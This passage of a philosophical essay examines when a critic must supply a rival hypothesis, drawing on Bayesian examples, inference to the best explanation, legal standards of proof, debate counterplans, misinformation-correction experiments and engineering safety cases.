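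There are good reasons not to make the explanation compulsory, though. A critic who couldn't yet put her doubt into words would have to keep quiet. A proponent with a weak case could avoid defending it by asking the critic to explain every challenge and then criticizing her explanation. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since Bruce can't easily tell whether a critic is hiding an objection or doesn't have one.

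Duties from outside the discussion can fill much of the gap. Van Laar and Krabbe distinguish fallacies, which break the rules of discussion, from faults, which break the rules of a particular institution. A journal referee who finds a fatal error and writes only "I am not convinced" has challenged the paper legitimately but has failed as a referee. If Wilma works in Bruce's laboratory, she probably had a duty to tell him about the detergent whether or not they were arguing. Van Laar also considers how rules of dialogue might encourage a critic to volunteer sufficiently specific objections when she isn't obliged to.

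In a commentary published with van Laar and Krabbe's paper, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal objects that critics don't have this responsibility in every kind of debate. When each side is trying to win, a critic who helps her adversary defeats her own purpose. A defence lawyer, for example, doesn't advise the prosecutor on how to repair his case. But Dascal values cooperation between critics and proponents, and quotes a 1695 letter in which Leibniz says he reads other people's work to improve himself and not to find their failures.

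His objection is right about contests, but van Laar and Krabbe describe discussions where both parties want to resolve a disagreement. If Wilma wants to know whether anything is alive in the tube, she has wasted a week of her own time as well as Bruce's.

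## When a critic must offer a rival hypothesis

A proponent who can't get a critic to say what she believes may instead ask her what else could explain his evidence. She can answer without taking a position on his conclusion. A rival conclusion is a claim that contradicts the proponent's and that the critic puts forward as true, so she has to defend it. A rival hypothesis is only another possible explanation of his evidence, and she can mention one that she thinks is improbable.

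Some rival hypotheses don't contradict the proponent's conclusion. A red lamp shining on an object would explain why it looks red, but the object may still be red. Others do contradict the conclusion, as "someone else killed the victim" contradicts the claim that the accused did it. Listeners may assume that a critic who raises this possibility believes it.

Whether a critic must offer a rival hypothesis depends on what the proponent claims to have ruled out and on what people will do if the proponent's argument fails.

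### Inference to the best explanation

Suppose you come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables gone. You conclude that someone broke in. This example, from Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, illustrates what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. You compare the explanations you can think of and accept the one that best explains the evidence.

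The comparison shows only that a break-in is a better explanation than the others you considered. To conclude that someone broke in, you also have to assume that the true explanation is probably among those you considered. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that people may have no reason to assume this, because their best explanation may be the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, adds that the problem would remain even if the best explanation of the evidence were generally true, because people can choose only among the explanations they have come up with.

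So anyone who argues this way is making a claim about the alternatives, whether or not they state it. One overlooked alternative can badly weaken their case, even if that alternative is probably false.

#### A hypothesis the critic thinks improbable

Bruce has a new argument that his test tube contains no life. He put a drop from the tube on a dish of nutrients, waited a week, and nothing grew. The tube came from a batch in which one tube in five is sterile, so the prior probability of his hypothesis, H, is 0.2. If the tube is sterile, there is a 0.9 chance that the dish stays empty, since one dish in ten picks up microbes from the air. Bruce assumes that if there is anything alive in the tube, the chance of an empty dish is only 0.01. The probability that the tube is sterile is then

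(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.18/0.188,

or about 0.96. His laboratory requires 0.9, so he has met the standard.

Wilma points out that some soil bacteria rarely grow in a laboratory dish. Let A be the hypothesis that the tube contains only bacteria of this kind. She gives A a prior probability of 0.1, and a 0.8 chance of leaving the dish empty if it is true. The prior for A comes out of the 0.8 that Bruce had given to everything other than H, which leaves 0.7 for the remaining possibilities. The probability of H is now

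0.18 / (0.18 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.18/0.267,

or about 0.67. The probability of A is 0.08/0.267, or about 0.30.

Bruce no longer meets the standard, although Wilma thinks A is probably false and the tube is probably sterile. If he replies, "So you believe it's full of soil bacteria?", she can truthfully say no. The empty dish is still evidence for H, which is more than three times as probable as before the experiment. Wilma has shown that the evidence is weaker than Bruce thought, much as an undercutting defeater would.

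She could have done this with a far less probable hypothesis. With the other numbers unchanged, A needs a prior of only about 0.015 to bring H down to 0.9, and A's posterior probability would then be about 0.06. For the rival conclusion, that the tube contains life, to be more likely than not, A would need a prior of about 0.22.

An alternative has this effect only if it is reasonably probable to begin with and makes the evidence much more likely than the proponent assumed. Bruce has already allowed for the possibility that the tube contains an ordinary microbe that nearly always grows in a dish, so naming it changes nothing. A prankster who boiled the dish overnight and killed whatever was growing there would explain the evidence perfectly, but if the prior probability of that is one in ten thousand, the probability of H stays at about 0.96.

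Naming A also helps Bruce choose his next test. Suppose he adds a dye that glows when it binds to DNA. The chance of no glow is 0.9 if the tube is sterile and 0.05 if it contains life of any kind. If nothing glows, the probability of H rises to about 0.97. Repeating the first experiment with another dish would have helped much less, since the soil bacteria would probably not have grown there either.

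#### Can she leave it unnamed?

Suppose Wilma doesn't know any microbiology, but she finds records showing that 11% of tubes known to contain life left the dish empty. If she replaces Bruce's 0.01 with 0.11, the probability of H is again about 0.67. She has no idea why the dishes stay empty, so she has offered no rival hypothesis, but her objection is as damaging as the one about soil bacteria. Bruce underestimated the chance of an empty dish if the tube isn't sterile, and an error rate can show this as well as an explanation can.

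Bayes's theorem is much harder to apply when the critic names no rival hypothesis. *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018) describes how to compare a complete set of theories by including a "catch-all", which stands for any theory nobody has thought of. But the calculation needs a prior probability for the catch-all and the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Nobody can say, for example, how likely a broken lock is if "something else happened". *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives* (Jellema, 2022) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the problem of estimating this second probability "utterly intractable".

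Choosing the prior is difficult too. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, its prior usually comes out of the catch-all, as the prior for A did. The philosopher John Earman pointed out that later hypotheses then get smaller and smaller shares. If Bruce had started by giving H a prior of 0.95, no newly discovered alternative could have had a prior above 0.05, however sensible it was. But to leave plenty of room for discoveries, he would have had to give H a low prior even if it was a good hypothesis.

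Comparing the quality of explanations doesn't solve the problem. Jellema, following Dellsén, notes that "nobody broke in" explains nothing about the mess in your house. A story in which aliens knocked over the furniture does explain it, though badly. If people always had to accept the best explanation available, someone whose only idea was the aliens would have to believe in them, and a critic could never object without an explanation of her own. These consequences are a reason to reject the rule rather than to require the critic to invent a better explanation.

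Defenders of inference to the best explanation have added conditions to the rule. Peter Lipton added that the best explanation must also be good enough. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, requires people to have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before they use the inference, so they can use it only fairly late in an inquiry. On Davey's version, if Bruce hasn't looked for other explanations, Wilma can ask what else he considered. She needs a rival hypothesis, or something like the error rate, only after he has given a good answer.

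*Bad Lots, Good Explanations* (Iranzo 2001) goes further and denies that the justification for believing an explanation depends on comparing it with rivals. This would make a critic's alternatives less important. But the tube example is hard to reconcile with this view, because H explained the empty dish as well after Wilma spoke as before, and its probability still fell from 0.96 to 0.67.

### Does it take a theory to beat a theory?

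Scientists often say that it takes a theory to beat a theory. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists who reject a paradigm without replacing it are giving up science itself. Imre Lakatos agreed on this point, though he disagreed with Kuhn about much else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he radically revised Karl Popper's account of what separates science from non-science. In his contribution to Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he held that nothing falsifies a theory until a better one appears.

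The history of astronomy shows why they thought so. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity implied. Astronomers kept Newton's theory. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had already led them to discover Neptune in 1846, so they looked for another unknown planet near the Sun, which they named Vulcan. They never found it. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with his general theory of relativity.

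Telling astronomers in 1900 to stop using Newton's theory would have been bad advice. The theory predicted eclipses and planetary positions very accurately, and nothing else available did so nearly as well. Astronomers also needed it to study the anomaly, because they could measure the extra motion only by subtracting what it predicted from what they observed.

It would still have been reasonable to doubt that the theory was exactly true, because by then astronomers had searched for Vulcan for several decades without finding it. A critic would not have needed to develop general relativity to say that something was probably wrong, either with the theory or with what astronomers believed about the matter near the Sun.

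Kuhn and Lakatos are most convincing about which theory scientists should work with. Scientists can only choose from the theories they have, and working with a flawed theory is often better than working with none. Belief is different because a scientist can always decline to believe any of the available theories. If she had to believe the best one until somebody improved on it, van Fraassen's objection would apply, since that theory might be the best of a bad lot.

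When a better theory exists, people can stop believing that the old one is exactly true and still use it. Engineers, for example, know that general relativity is more accurate than Newton's theory, but they still use Newton's theory to design bridges.

#### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford doubts many current theories without proposing replacements. As Jellema explains, Stanford argues from the history of science that today's scientists have probably failed to think of some theories that would explain their evidence. Past scientists repeatedly failed in this way, and their successors went on to accept some of the theories they had missed. Stanford thus argues that a rival hypothesis exists without identifying it.

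Someone who makes this argument has to defend a claim about history, and her opponents can reply that their field is different. Jellema lists several factors that philosophers of science think are relevant: how difficult the problem is, how skilled and dogmatic the researchers are, and how long they have been looking for alternatives. A theory that a few people proposed last year for a complicated phenomenon is more vulnerable than one that thousands of people have spent a century trying to replace.

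Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, whom Jellema cites, hold that evidence that a theory has no plausible alternatives can make the theory more probable. A long, unsuccessful search for one is some evidence that none exists, provided that the search would probably have found it if it did.

*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) includes unknown theories in its calculation. Supersymmetry is a proposed extension of the standard model of particle physics. For each piece of evidence that supersymmetry or a related group of theories could explain, the Bayesian model adds a hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. How much the evidence should raise confidence in supersymmetry then depends crucially on the prior probability of these unnamed alternatives. A physicist who thinks other explanations are easy to come by can be unimpressed by supersymmetry's successes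 without having an alternative herself. Her estimate is open to challenge, and Salmon's worry about where the numbers come from applies to her as much as to her opponents.

Even if Stanford is right, his argument gives scientists no reason to switch from one theory to another, because it applies equally to every theory in a field with the same record. At most it gives them a reason to spend more time looking for new theories.

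### Does the defence need its own story?

The prosecution in a criminal trial has the burden of persuasion, so a defence lawyer should be able to win just by discrediting its evidence, and many try to. Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025), a post on an American legal blog, says that the defence often presents no "story" at all.

The post criticises the relative plausibility theory, which the American law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo developed as an alternative to accounts of proof based on probability. They think that judges and juries reach verdicts by comparing explanations of the evidence. Ho (2019), in *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, stresses that on this theory judges and juries compare a hypothesis with one or more specific alternatives, not with its negation. The alternatives may come from a party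 or from the judge or jury. In civil cases, the more plausible explanation wins. In criminal cases, the prosecution wins only if there is a plausible explanation consistent with guilt and none consistent with innocence.

The second condition doesn't require the defendant to supply an innocent explanation, since a juror might think of one. But if nobody can, and the prosecution's account is plausible, he loses. The defence can also argue that the first condition isn't met. If the main witness turns out to be lying, the prosecution's account may stop being plausible, and then the case fails even if nobody offers another account.

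#### Replies to Allen and Pardo

This second way of winning makes some critics question what is relative about the theory. Ho mainly objects to the idea that legal proof is comparative. *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* also finds it unclear what the comparison involves in criminal trials, where the standard is not simply which of two accounts is better. Schachtman Law similarly argues that judges can end a case early or exclude expert witnesses without comparing stories in detail, and that a verdict may depend only on whether the story of the party with the burden of proof is plausible.

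Others object to different parts of the theory. Schwartz and Sober argue that it doesn't avoid the puzzle about claims with several parts, such as the offer and acceptance in the contract case. Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, calls the theory an important contribution but an incomplete description of how people draw inferences from evidence. Allen and Pardo, in *Clarifying relative plausibility*, reply to twenty commentaries at once, partly by adding detail to answer the charge that the theory was ambiguous.

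The criminal standard has another problem, which matters when the defence doesn't favour any one explanation. Suppose the probability of guilt is 0.8 and there are ten innocent explanations of the evidence, each with a probability of 0.02. If 0.02 is too low to make an explanation plausible, both of Allen and Pardo's conditions hold and the jury should convict. But the probability of innocence is 0.2, which is far too high for a conviction on any of the usual numerical interpretations of reasonable doubt. A defence lawyer could therefore reasonably list all ten explanations without arguing that any particular one is true.

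In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Gardiner proposes that the prosecution should have to rule out every relevant way its claim could be mistaken, instead of reaching a numerical threshold. This standard suits the critic's position better, because a possible error can be relevant even if nobody believes it occurred. The two sides would then argue about which possibilities are relevant.

#### "Something else happened"

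Jellema notes that defendants occasionally argue that something else happened without saying what. By Allen and Pardo's standard, this can't count as a plausible explanation of the evidence, for the same reason that "nobody broke in" can't explain the broken lock. Jellema thinks it can still be a good argument, because a court should not consider guilt proven if its evidence suggests that there is probably a plausible innocent scenario nobody has thought of.

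The defence therefore has to give a reason to suspect a gap. It could show that the police investigated only one suspect. Or it could point out that none of the timelines suggested so far, including the prosecution's, makes sense, which would mean that the court is probably missing something.

Jellema compares two imaginary detectives. A lazy detective arrives at a jewellery shop where the staff are holding the alleged robber. He confesses, and the cameras show him threatening the staff. She takes a few sloppy statements and leaves. A conscientious detective investigates a complicated murder with conflicting witnesses and misleading traces. She has a suspect with a motive and has tried hard to think of another explanation, but she can't see how the evidence fits together.

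Jellema describes a lazy detective who is justified in thinking that she hasn't missed a plausible alternative, and a conscientious detective who isn't. Jellema uses these cases against the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who holds that a set of explanations is good enough if people constructed it responsibly. For Jellema, a careful investigation is only one kind of evidence that nothing is missing, along with the quality of the existing explanations, the quality of the evidence and the difficulty of the case.

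This seems right, and it explains why "something else happened" can be a good defence in one trial and a hopeless one in another. If someone finds a body deep in a forest, with no witnesses, no fingerprints and no clear sign of whether the death was natural, it is a serious possibility. In the jewellery case, the confession, the staff and the camera footage would all have to be misleading, so a lawyer who wants an acquittal needs to explain how that could have happened.

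A suggested alternative doesn't have to be complete. In an earlier article, Jellema discusses a real case in which a woman was killed in a forest, most likely either by her husband or by a madman who jumped out of the bushes. A lawyer for the husband could raise the second possibility without knowing who the madman was, but her argument would be stronger with some sign that he existed. *Recht doen aan alternatieve scenario's* (2015), a study of verdicts in Dutch criminal cases, reports that the mere possibility of another scenario does not create reasonable doubt. When there is enough evidence to convict, the courts reject unsupported alternative stories, as well as unusual stories that the defence raises late.

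So the defence never has to prove an alternative account, but against strong evidence it may lose without one. This is a tactical burden. It is less clear who should have to deal with unconceived alternatives. Jellema mentions several possibilities, including making the prosecution prove that it considered everything relevant and leaving it to the defence to raise the issue. One could combine these by copying the rule for self-defence. The defence would have to produce some reason to think that an alternative is missing, and the prosecution would then have to persuade the jury that none is. This would spare prosecutors from answering a vague worry in every trial, and it wouldn't force an innocent person to solve the crime. (Whether jurors in practice hold the lack of a story against a defendant is a matter for experiments.)

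### Choices that can't wait

A scientist can suspend judgement, and a jury with doubts can acquit, but a driver who is running late has to choose a road when he reaches a fork. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the left road is correct, because he remembers seeing a sign. If his passenger convinces him that he has a terrible memory for signs, and the probability drops to 0.55, he should still go left.

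The passenger has weakened his argument as much as many successful critics do, but she hasn't given him a reason to do anything differently. Since both mistakes are equally bad, she can change his decision only by supporting a rival conclusion, which means making it more likely that he should go right. The handyman, by contrast, would lose little by refusing the ladder.

If the driver can stop and ask for directions, the passenger's objection matters again. Stopping may not have been worth the delay when the driver was 70% sure, but it may be worth it now that the objection has made him less sure. People who say there is no time for criticism sometimes overlook an option like this.

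Most plans fall somewhere between the fork and the ladder, because doing nothing is possible but has drawbacks. Imagine that a town wants to put traffic lights at a dangerous junction, where they would prevent four accidents a year. A resident objects that drivers will brake suddenly at the lights and cause one new accident a year. She is right, but there would still be three fewer accidents a year with the lights than without them. If the lights would cause five new accidents, her objection would be decisive, and she wouldn't need to suggest another plan. In both cases the town has to compare the lights with leaving the junction alone.

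#### Counterplans

Policy debate, a competitive activity in American schools and universities, makes these roles explicit. The affirmative team proposes a plan for carrying out the motion, and the negative team opposes it. The side that wants change has the burden of proof. San José State University's *Government and Opposition Burdens*, a handout that calls the affirmative by its parliamentary name, the government, says this team must show that a problem exists, what causes it, and how to solve it. A case that would be good enough if nobody answered it temporarily suspends the presumption against change.

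The negative can refute the case by arguing that the problem is small, that the plan won't solve it, or that the plan's disadvantages outweigh its benefits. *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2020) includes both disadvantages and counterplans among the negative's main options. A team that only refutes the plan leaves things as they are, and it doesn't have to propose a policy of its own.

A counterplan is an alternative policy that the negative proposes, such as a roundabout at the junction that would prevent five accidents a year. A negative that proposes one no longer has to argue that the junction is safe enough. But as Fiveable's study guide *Burden shifting* explains, it takes on the burden of proving that the counterplan is better than the affirmative's plan.

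The counterplan must also compete with the plan, which means that choosing it must be a reason not to adopt the plan. The 3NR's *Digging Into The Debate Theory Archives* (2021), a series on a debate website, quotes Lichtman and Rohrer's 1975 definition, which says that adopting the counterplan must be "tantamount to rejecting the policy system offered by the affirmative team". The town can't have both a roundabout and traffic lights at the same small junction, so the roundabout competes with the lights. Suppose the negative instead proposes a lower speed limit on another road, which would prevent six accidents a year. This is a better policy than the lights, but it is no objection to them, because the town could do both and prevent ten.

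A critic who offers an alternative has to show that people can choose it and that they would have to give up the plan to do so. Outside debating, people often forget this. For example, the objection that the money for a museum would do more good in a hospital is a good one only if the money would go to the hospital when the museum doesn't get built.

Debate theorists disagree about where the presumption lies after the negative offers a counterplan. According to Fiveable, some say it moves to the counterplan, and others say it stays with the status quo. The 3NR reports a third rule, which gives it to whichever policy requires less change. This rule makes some sense for real decisions when people know less about the effects of large changes. But a small change isn't always safer. For example, a town that knew its junction was deadly would have little reason to prefer the policy that changed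 it least.

If the roundabout turns out to be impossible to build, the negative has failed to establish its counterplan. This doesn't make the traffic lights any better, and earlier objections to them still count. In a real town meeting, a resident who has pointed out a serious fault in the lights is still right about that fault, even if the roundabout they then propose is unworkable.

### When a critic owes a rival

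What she owes in these cases ranges from a bare possibility to a full defence of another view.

- The proponent has looked for other explanations and given good reasons for rejecting those he found. Wilma can ask Bruce what else might leave the dish empty, but once he has answered, she needs a possibility he missed or evidence that his method fails too often. A rival hypothesis is enough, and she can think it improbable.

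- She wants people to stop using a theory. An astronomer in 1900 could doubt Newton's theory without replacing it. To persuade her colleagues to stop calculating with it, she would have needed a better tool, or an argument that they would do better with none.

- Several strong pieces of evidence would all have to be misleading for her doubt to be right. The lawyer for the man in the jewellery shop has no legal duty to explain the confession and the camera footage, but she will probably lose unless she suggests how they could mislead or gives a specific reason to think that the court has missed something.

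- People have to act at once, and every option is a rival to the others. The passenger at the fork has to argue that the road on the right is more likely to be correct if she wants the driver to take it.

- The plan is better than doing nothing even after they accept her objection. The resident who is right about one extra accident a year must find a better option if she wants the town to reject the lights.

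- She has already recommended an alternative. The team that proposes the roundabout has to show that it would work, that it would be better than the lights, and that the town can't have both.

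## Experiments on criticism with and without an alternative

A critic who doesn't owe anyone a rival hypothesis may still find it hard to persuade people without one. Psychologists have tested this by giving people information, correcting it, and checking whether they still rely on it. They call the tendency to keep relying on corrected information the continued influence effect.

### The warehouse fire

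In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) had University of Michigan undergraduates read a series of short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse. A fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire, and a police investigator reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Then the investigator sends a correction saying the closet was empty.

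In one experiment, 81 students read different versions of the story. Some never saw the correction, and some saw it but learned nothing more about the cause. Others saw it and then read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums, which pointed to arson. A control group read about the rags but never about paint or gas. Everyone then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" The table shows the average number of answers of each kind.

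| | No correction | Correction only | Correction and arson evidence | Arson evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences involving the paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Inferences involving arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct references to the paint and gas | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

The correction alone barely changed the students' inferences, although 95% of that group remembered it. Adding the arson evidence greatly reduced inferences about the paint and gas. But students who saw this evidence still mentioned the paint and gas directly, without noting the correction, about as often as students who got no alternative.

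Another of Johnson and Seifert's experiments, with 61 students, supports their view that people keep using discredited information when they have no other way to connect the events of a story. In one version, a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, and the closet was empty from the start. Most readers remembered what the shop sold, but they made only 1.13 inferences about paint and gas, while readers who had seen the closet story and its correction made 3.40. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), which later studies usually cite, also reports that a plausible alternative cause reduces the effect more than a simple negation does.

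These answers don't show that the students believed the paint caused the fire. In the experiment with 61 students, nearly two thirds referred to the paint and gas at least once as though the information were still valid, but only 13% named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. A student asked to explain the explosions may write down the paint for lack of a better answer.

The correction is also stronger than a doubter's criticism. If the closet was empty, paint in it can't have caused the fire, so the investigator has given the readers a reason to reject the explanation. A critic who only pointed out that nobody had checked the closet would have given them a reason to suspend judgement. The experiment didn't test this weaker criticism, though people who ignore a flat correction might ignore it too. Johnson and Seifert cite a 1975 study by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard that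 comes closer to testing it, in which people kept relying on discredited information when they judged their own or other people's ability at a task. Someone who learns that her good score was fake may still be good at the task, so the news undercuts her belief without showing it to be false.

The rags in the fire story were also evidence for the alternative, arson. The experiment therefore compared a correction alone with a correction plus evidence for a rival conclusion. It doesn't show what happens when a critic mentions a rival hypothesis that she has no evidence for and may think improbable.

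### Has the advantage held up?

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the basic experiment online with 44 French speakers. Twenty-one read about the paint and gas and then the correction, while 23 read from the start that the closet was empty. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four answers, one of which fitted the discredited story. Those who had read the story and its correction gave this answer an average of 21.7 points out of 60. The others gave it an average of 15.8, close to the 15 it would get from an even split.

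The difference is 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in Johnson and Seifert's original experiment. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3. Laurent and colleagues recommend giving people an alternative explanation, but they didn't test one.

Laurent and colleagues also discuss a less clear result from *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2019). In two of its experiments, the control group never read that there was paint in the closet, but did read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as those who had read the original claim. Connor Desai and Reimers think that mentioning the paint was enough to influence the control group. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction may have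 worked, so both groups made only the references people would make anyway.

*Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (2021) included alternatives in its design and compared people who got a correction with people who got none and people who never saw the misinformation. An alternative made people rely less on the discredited information, but only occasionally made them behave as though they had never seen it.

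Reviews of many studies also support this, though less directly. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation in the face of correction*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a tiny average effect after correction, a correlation of 0.05 that was only just statistically significant. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, which fits Johnson and Seifert's explanation, but a correction can be coherent without supplying another cause. More recently, PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* reported on an analysis of attempts to change conspiracy beliefs. Alternative explanations seemed to help there too, but the results varied widely, and some interventions appeared to strengthen the beliefs.

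Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work in general. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies of misinformation about science concluded that attempts to correct it were, on average, unsuccessful. The estimated benefit was 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes this conclusion, and *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) defends it. Neither position settles how much an alternative adds to a correction.

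The results depend a good deal on the story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* used both the warehouse fire and a story about a van crash. After a plain correction, 65% of the people who read about the fire acknowledged the correction but still referred to the misinformation at least once, compared with 22% of those who read about the crash. The study also tested corrections that explained where the misinformation came from. In the fire story, the figure was 50% when the correction attributed the misinformation to a lie and 81% when it attributed it to an error, so explaining how a mistake arose may not work as well as telling people what really happened.

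We can therefore be fairly confident that a good alternative helps, but we don't know how much it would help outside these experiments. Much of the evidence comes from students or young adults who read an invented story once, with nothing at stake. Laurent and colleagues didn't let people go back to earlier messages. Journal referees can reread a paper and question its author, and jurors can discuss the evidence with each other, so they may be better at dropping a bad explanation, though perhaps worse if they have already defended it in public.

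### Alternative suspects

A defence lawyer can say that someone else committed the crime without saying who, which American trial lawyers call the SODDI defence ("some other dude did it"), or she can point to a particular person. In *Unpacking the doubt in 'beyond a reasonable doubt'*, Tenney, Cleary and Spellman (2009) studied whether naming a suspect helps the defence by varying the number of alternative suspects in a case they gave mock jurors. Plausible alternative stories led to more not-guilty verdicts.

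The Jury Expert (2009), a journal for trial consultants, reports that an alternative suspect can help the defendant even if jurors don't believe that the suspect did it. So a rival hypothesis can be enough, and the defence needn't establish a rival conclusion. But adding more suspects brought no further benefit. The journal's explanation is that jurors construct a story of the crime and match it to a verdict. If that is right, a second plausible story may be enough to unsettle them, and a third would add little.

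This is a problem for the lawyer imagined earlier, who lists ten innocent explanations with a probability of 0.02 each. Her argument depends on jurors adding the probabilities to get 0.2. If they instead ask whether any single story is plausible, ten weak stories may help her client less than one good one.

The jurors in the experiment may not have made a mistake. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the defendant is innocent, and then hears about one other suspect. If she had overlooked people like him, she should now think innocence more likely. Hahn and Hartmann (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt and Alternative Hypotheses*, analyse how learning about a possible alternative can affect the probability of guilt in this way, even though no new evidence links the alternative to the crime. But if she had already counted the second and third suspects in the 0.2, as "someone else", learning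 their names shouldn't change her verdict.

### Who seems to have the burden

In other experiments, people judged the burden of proof directly. *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (Bailenson and Rips, 1996) treats the burden as a matter of degree, so a speaker with more of it has to do more to prove that he or she is correct. In experiments that Bailenson and Rips (1997) presented at a conference, people read conversational arguments and judged how convincing each claim was and how much of the burden each speaker had. They assigned more of the burden to whoever made the first claim, even when they found the two speakers' claims equally convincing. They also found a claim less convincing in the first part of an argument than on its own.

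These judgements would fit pragma-dialectics if the other speaker only doubted the first claim, but not if she asserted the opposite. People who assign more of the burden to the first speaker in that case may be confusing who has more to prove with who has to begin.

A critic usually speaks second, so these results suggest that listeners may expect more from the proponent than from the critic. But listeners may still rely on the proponent's claim when he fails to support it. Many of the students who remembered that the closet was empty still used the paint theory to explain the explosions, even though they had good reason to think it had failed.

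### Are people reasoning badly?

Some of the continued influence effect may come from good reasoning. The investigator in the fire story has already sent one wrong message, so readers might not fully trust his next one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the correction is wrong and the closet did contain paint and gas. If the oily smoke and explosions are five times as likely with paint and gas in the closet as without them, the odds rise from 1/9 to 5/9, which is a probability of about 0.36. Once she learns about the gasoline, it explains the smoke and explosions whether or not there was paint, so they stop being evidence of paint and the probability falls back to about 0.1.

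A reader may also wonder why the story mentions paint if it has nothing to do with the fire. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *The Implications of Corrections*, put this question in their subtitle, "Then Why Did You Mention It?" People normally expect others to tell them things that matter, and a real report that described the contents of a closet for no reason would be odd.

If a critic would probably have found and mentioned a good alternative, her failure to do so is negative evidence that makes such an alternative less likely to exist. Scientists in many fields routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence, as Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir note in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*

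The formula for Bruce's negative phosphorus test also shows how much the defence's failure to present a plausible innocent explanation lowers the probability that one exists. Suppose that probability is 0.3 before the defence speaks. If the defence had a 0.9 chance of presenting any such explanation that existed, its failure to do so lowers the probability to about 0.04. If it had a 0.1 chance, the probability falls only to about 0.28.

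A juror can reasonably learn something when a well-funded defence team offers no alternative account after a year of investigation, but she should learn very little when the lawyer got the case yesterday. Similarly, a referee who spends an afternoon on a paper and finds a flaw in its statistics probably wouldn't have discovered the true explanation of the data in that time, so his failure to offer one hardly supports the author's explanation.

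This defence of the listeners doesn't explain why someone who fully accepts that the closet was empty should go on mentioning the paint. A critic's silence about alternatives also doesn't repair the argument she criticised. Her silence is separate and usually weak evidence for the conclusion, and listeners count it twice if they have already taken the lack of known alternatives into account.

### Persuading people and owing them an alternative

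Even if listeners nearly always needed an alternative before they would give up a claim, critics wouldn't necessarily have a duty to supply one, because an objection can be good without changing anyone's mind. Wilma's objection that Bruce's test chemical had expired would be just as good if everyone in the laboratory forgot it.

Supplying an alternative just to be persuasive can also do harm. The students who read the correction and the arson evidence made 4.00 inferences about arson on average, nearly as many as the 4.33 among those who had never read about paint and gas. If a critic had instead made up the arson explanation and listeners had responded the same way, they would have replaced one unsupported explanation with another, and the warehouse owner might have been blamed for the fire.

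A critic who has no good alternative can still make her objection easier to use. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), an eye-movement study using fictional news stories, found that discredited information influenced people's judgements significantly less when they were explicitly reminded of it. The reminder also helped them remember the retraction. In the conspiracy research that PsyPost describes, checking specific claims, including dates and numbers, tended to work better than encouraging general scepticism. Wilma could therefore remind her colleagues that Bruce inferred the absence of phosphorus from a particular test, and tell them when the chemical expired.

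## How safety cases handle objections

Wilma's colleagues are less likely to forget her objection if somebody writes it down next to the step it concerns. Engineers can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) says that the organisation producing the case looks for hazards in the system, chooses ways to control them, and sets out evidence that the controls are adequate. An assessor then decides whether to accept the case. An assurance case is the same kind of argument about any important property, such as security.

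Safety cases spread through British industries where one accident could kill many people. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended requiring operators to submit a safety case for every offshore installation, and regulations made this mandatory in 1992.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain why engineers can't replace a safety case with testing. The critical systems of a commercial aircraft must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about a half. Engineers would have to test it for about a billion hours, which is 115,000 years, or over a century with a thousand copies running at once. They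 therefore need other reasons to think that the system has few faults, and they set those reasons out in the safety case. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, then n hours without failure make about another 10n likely.

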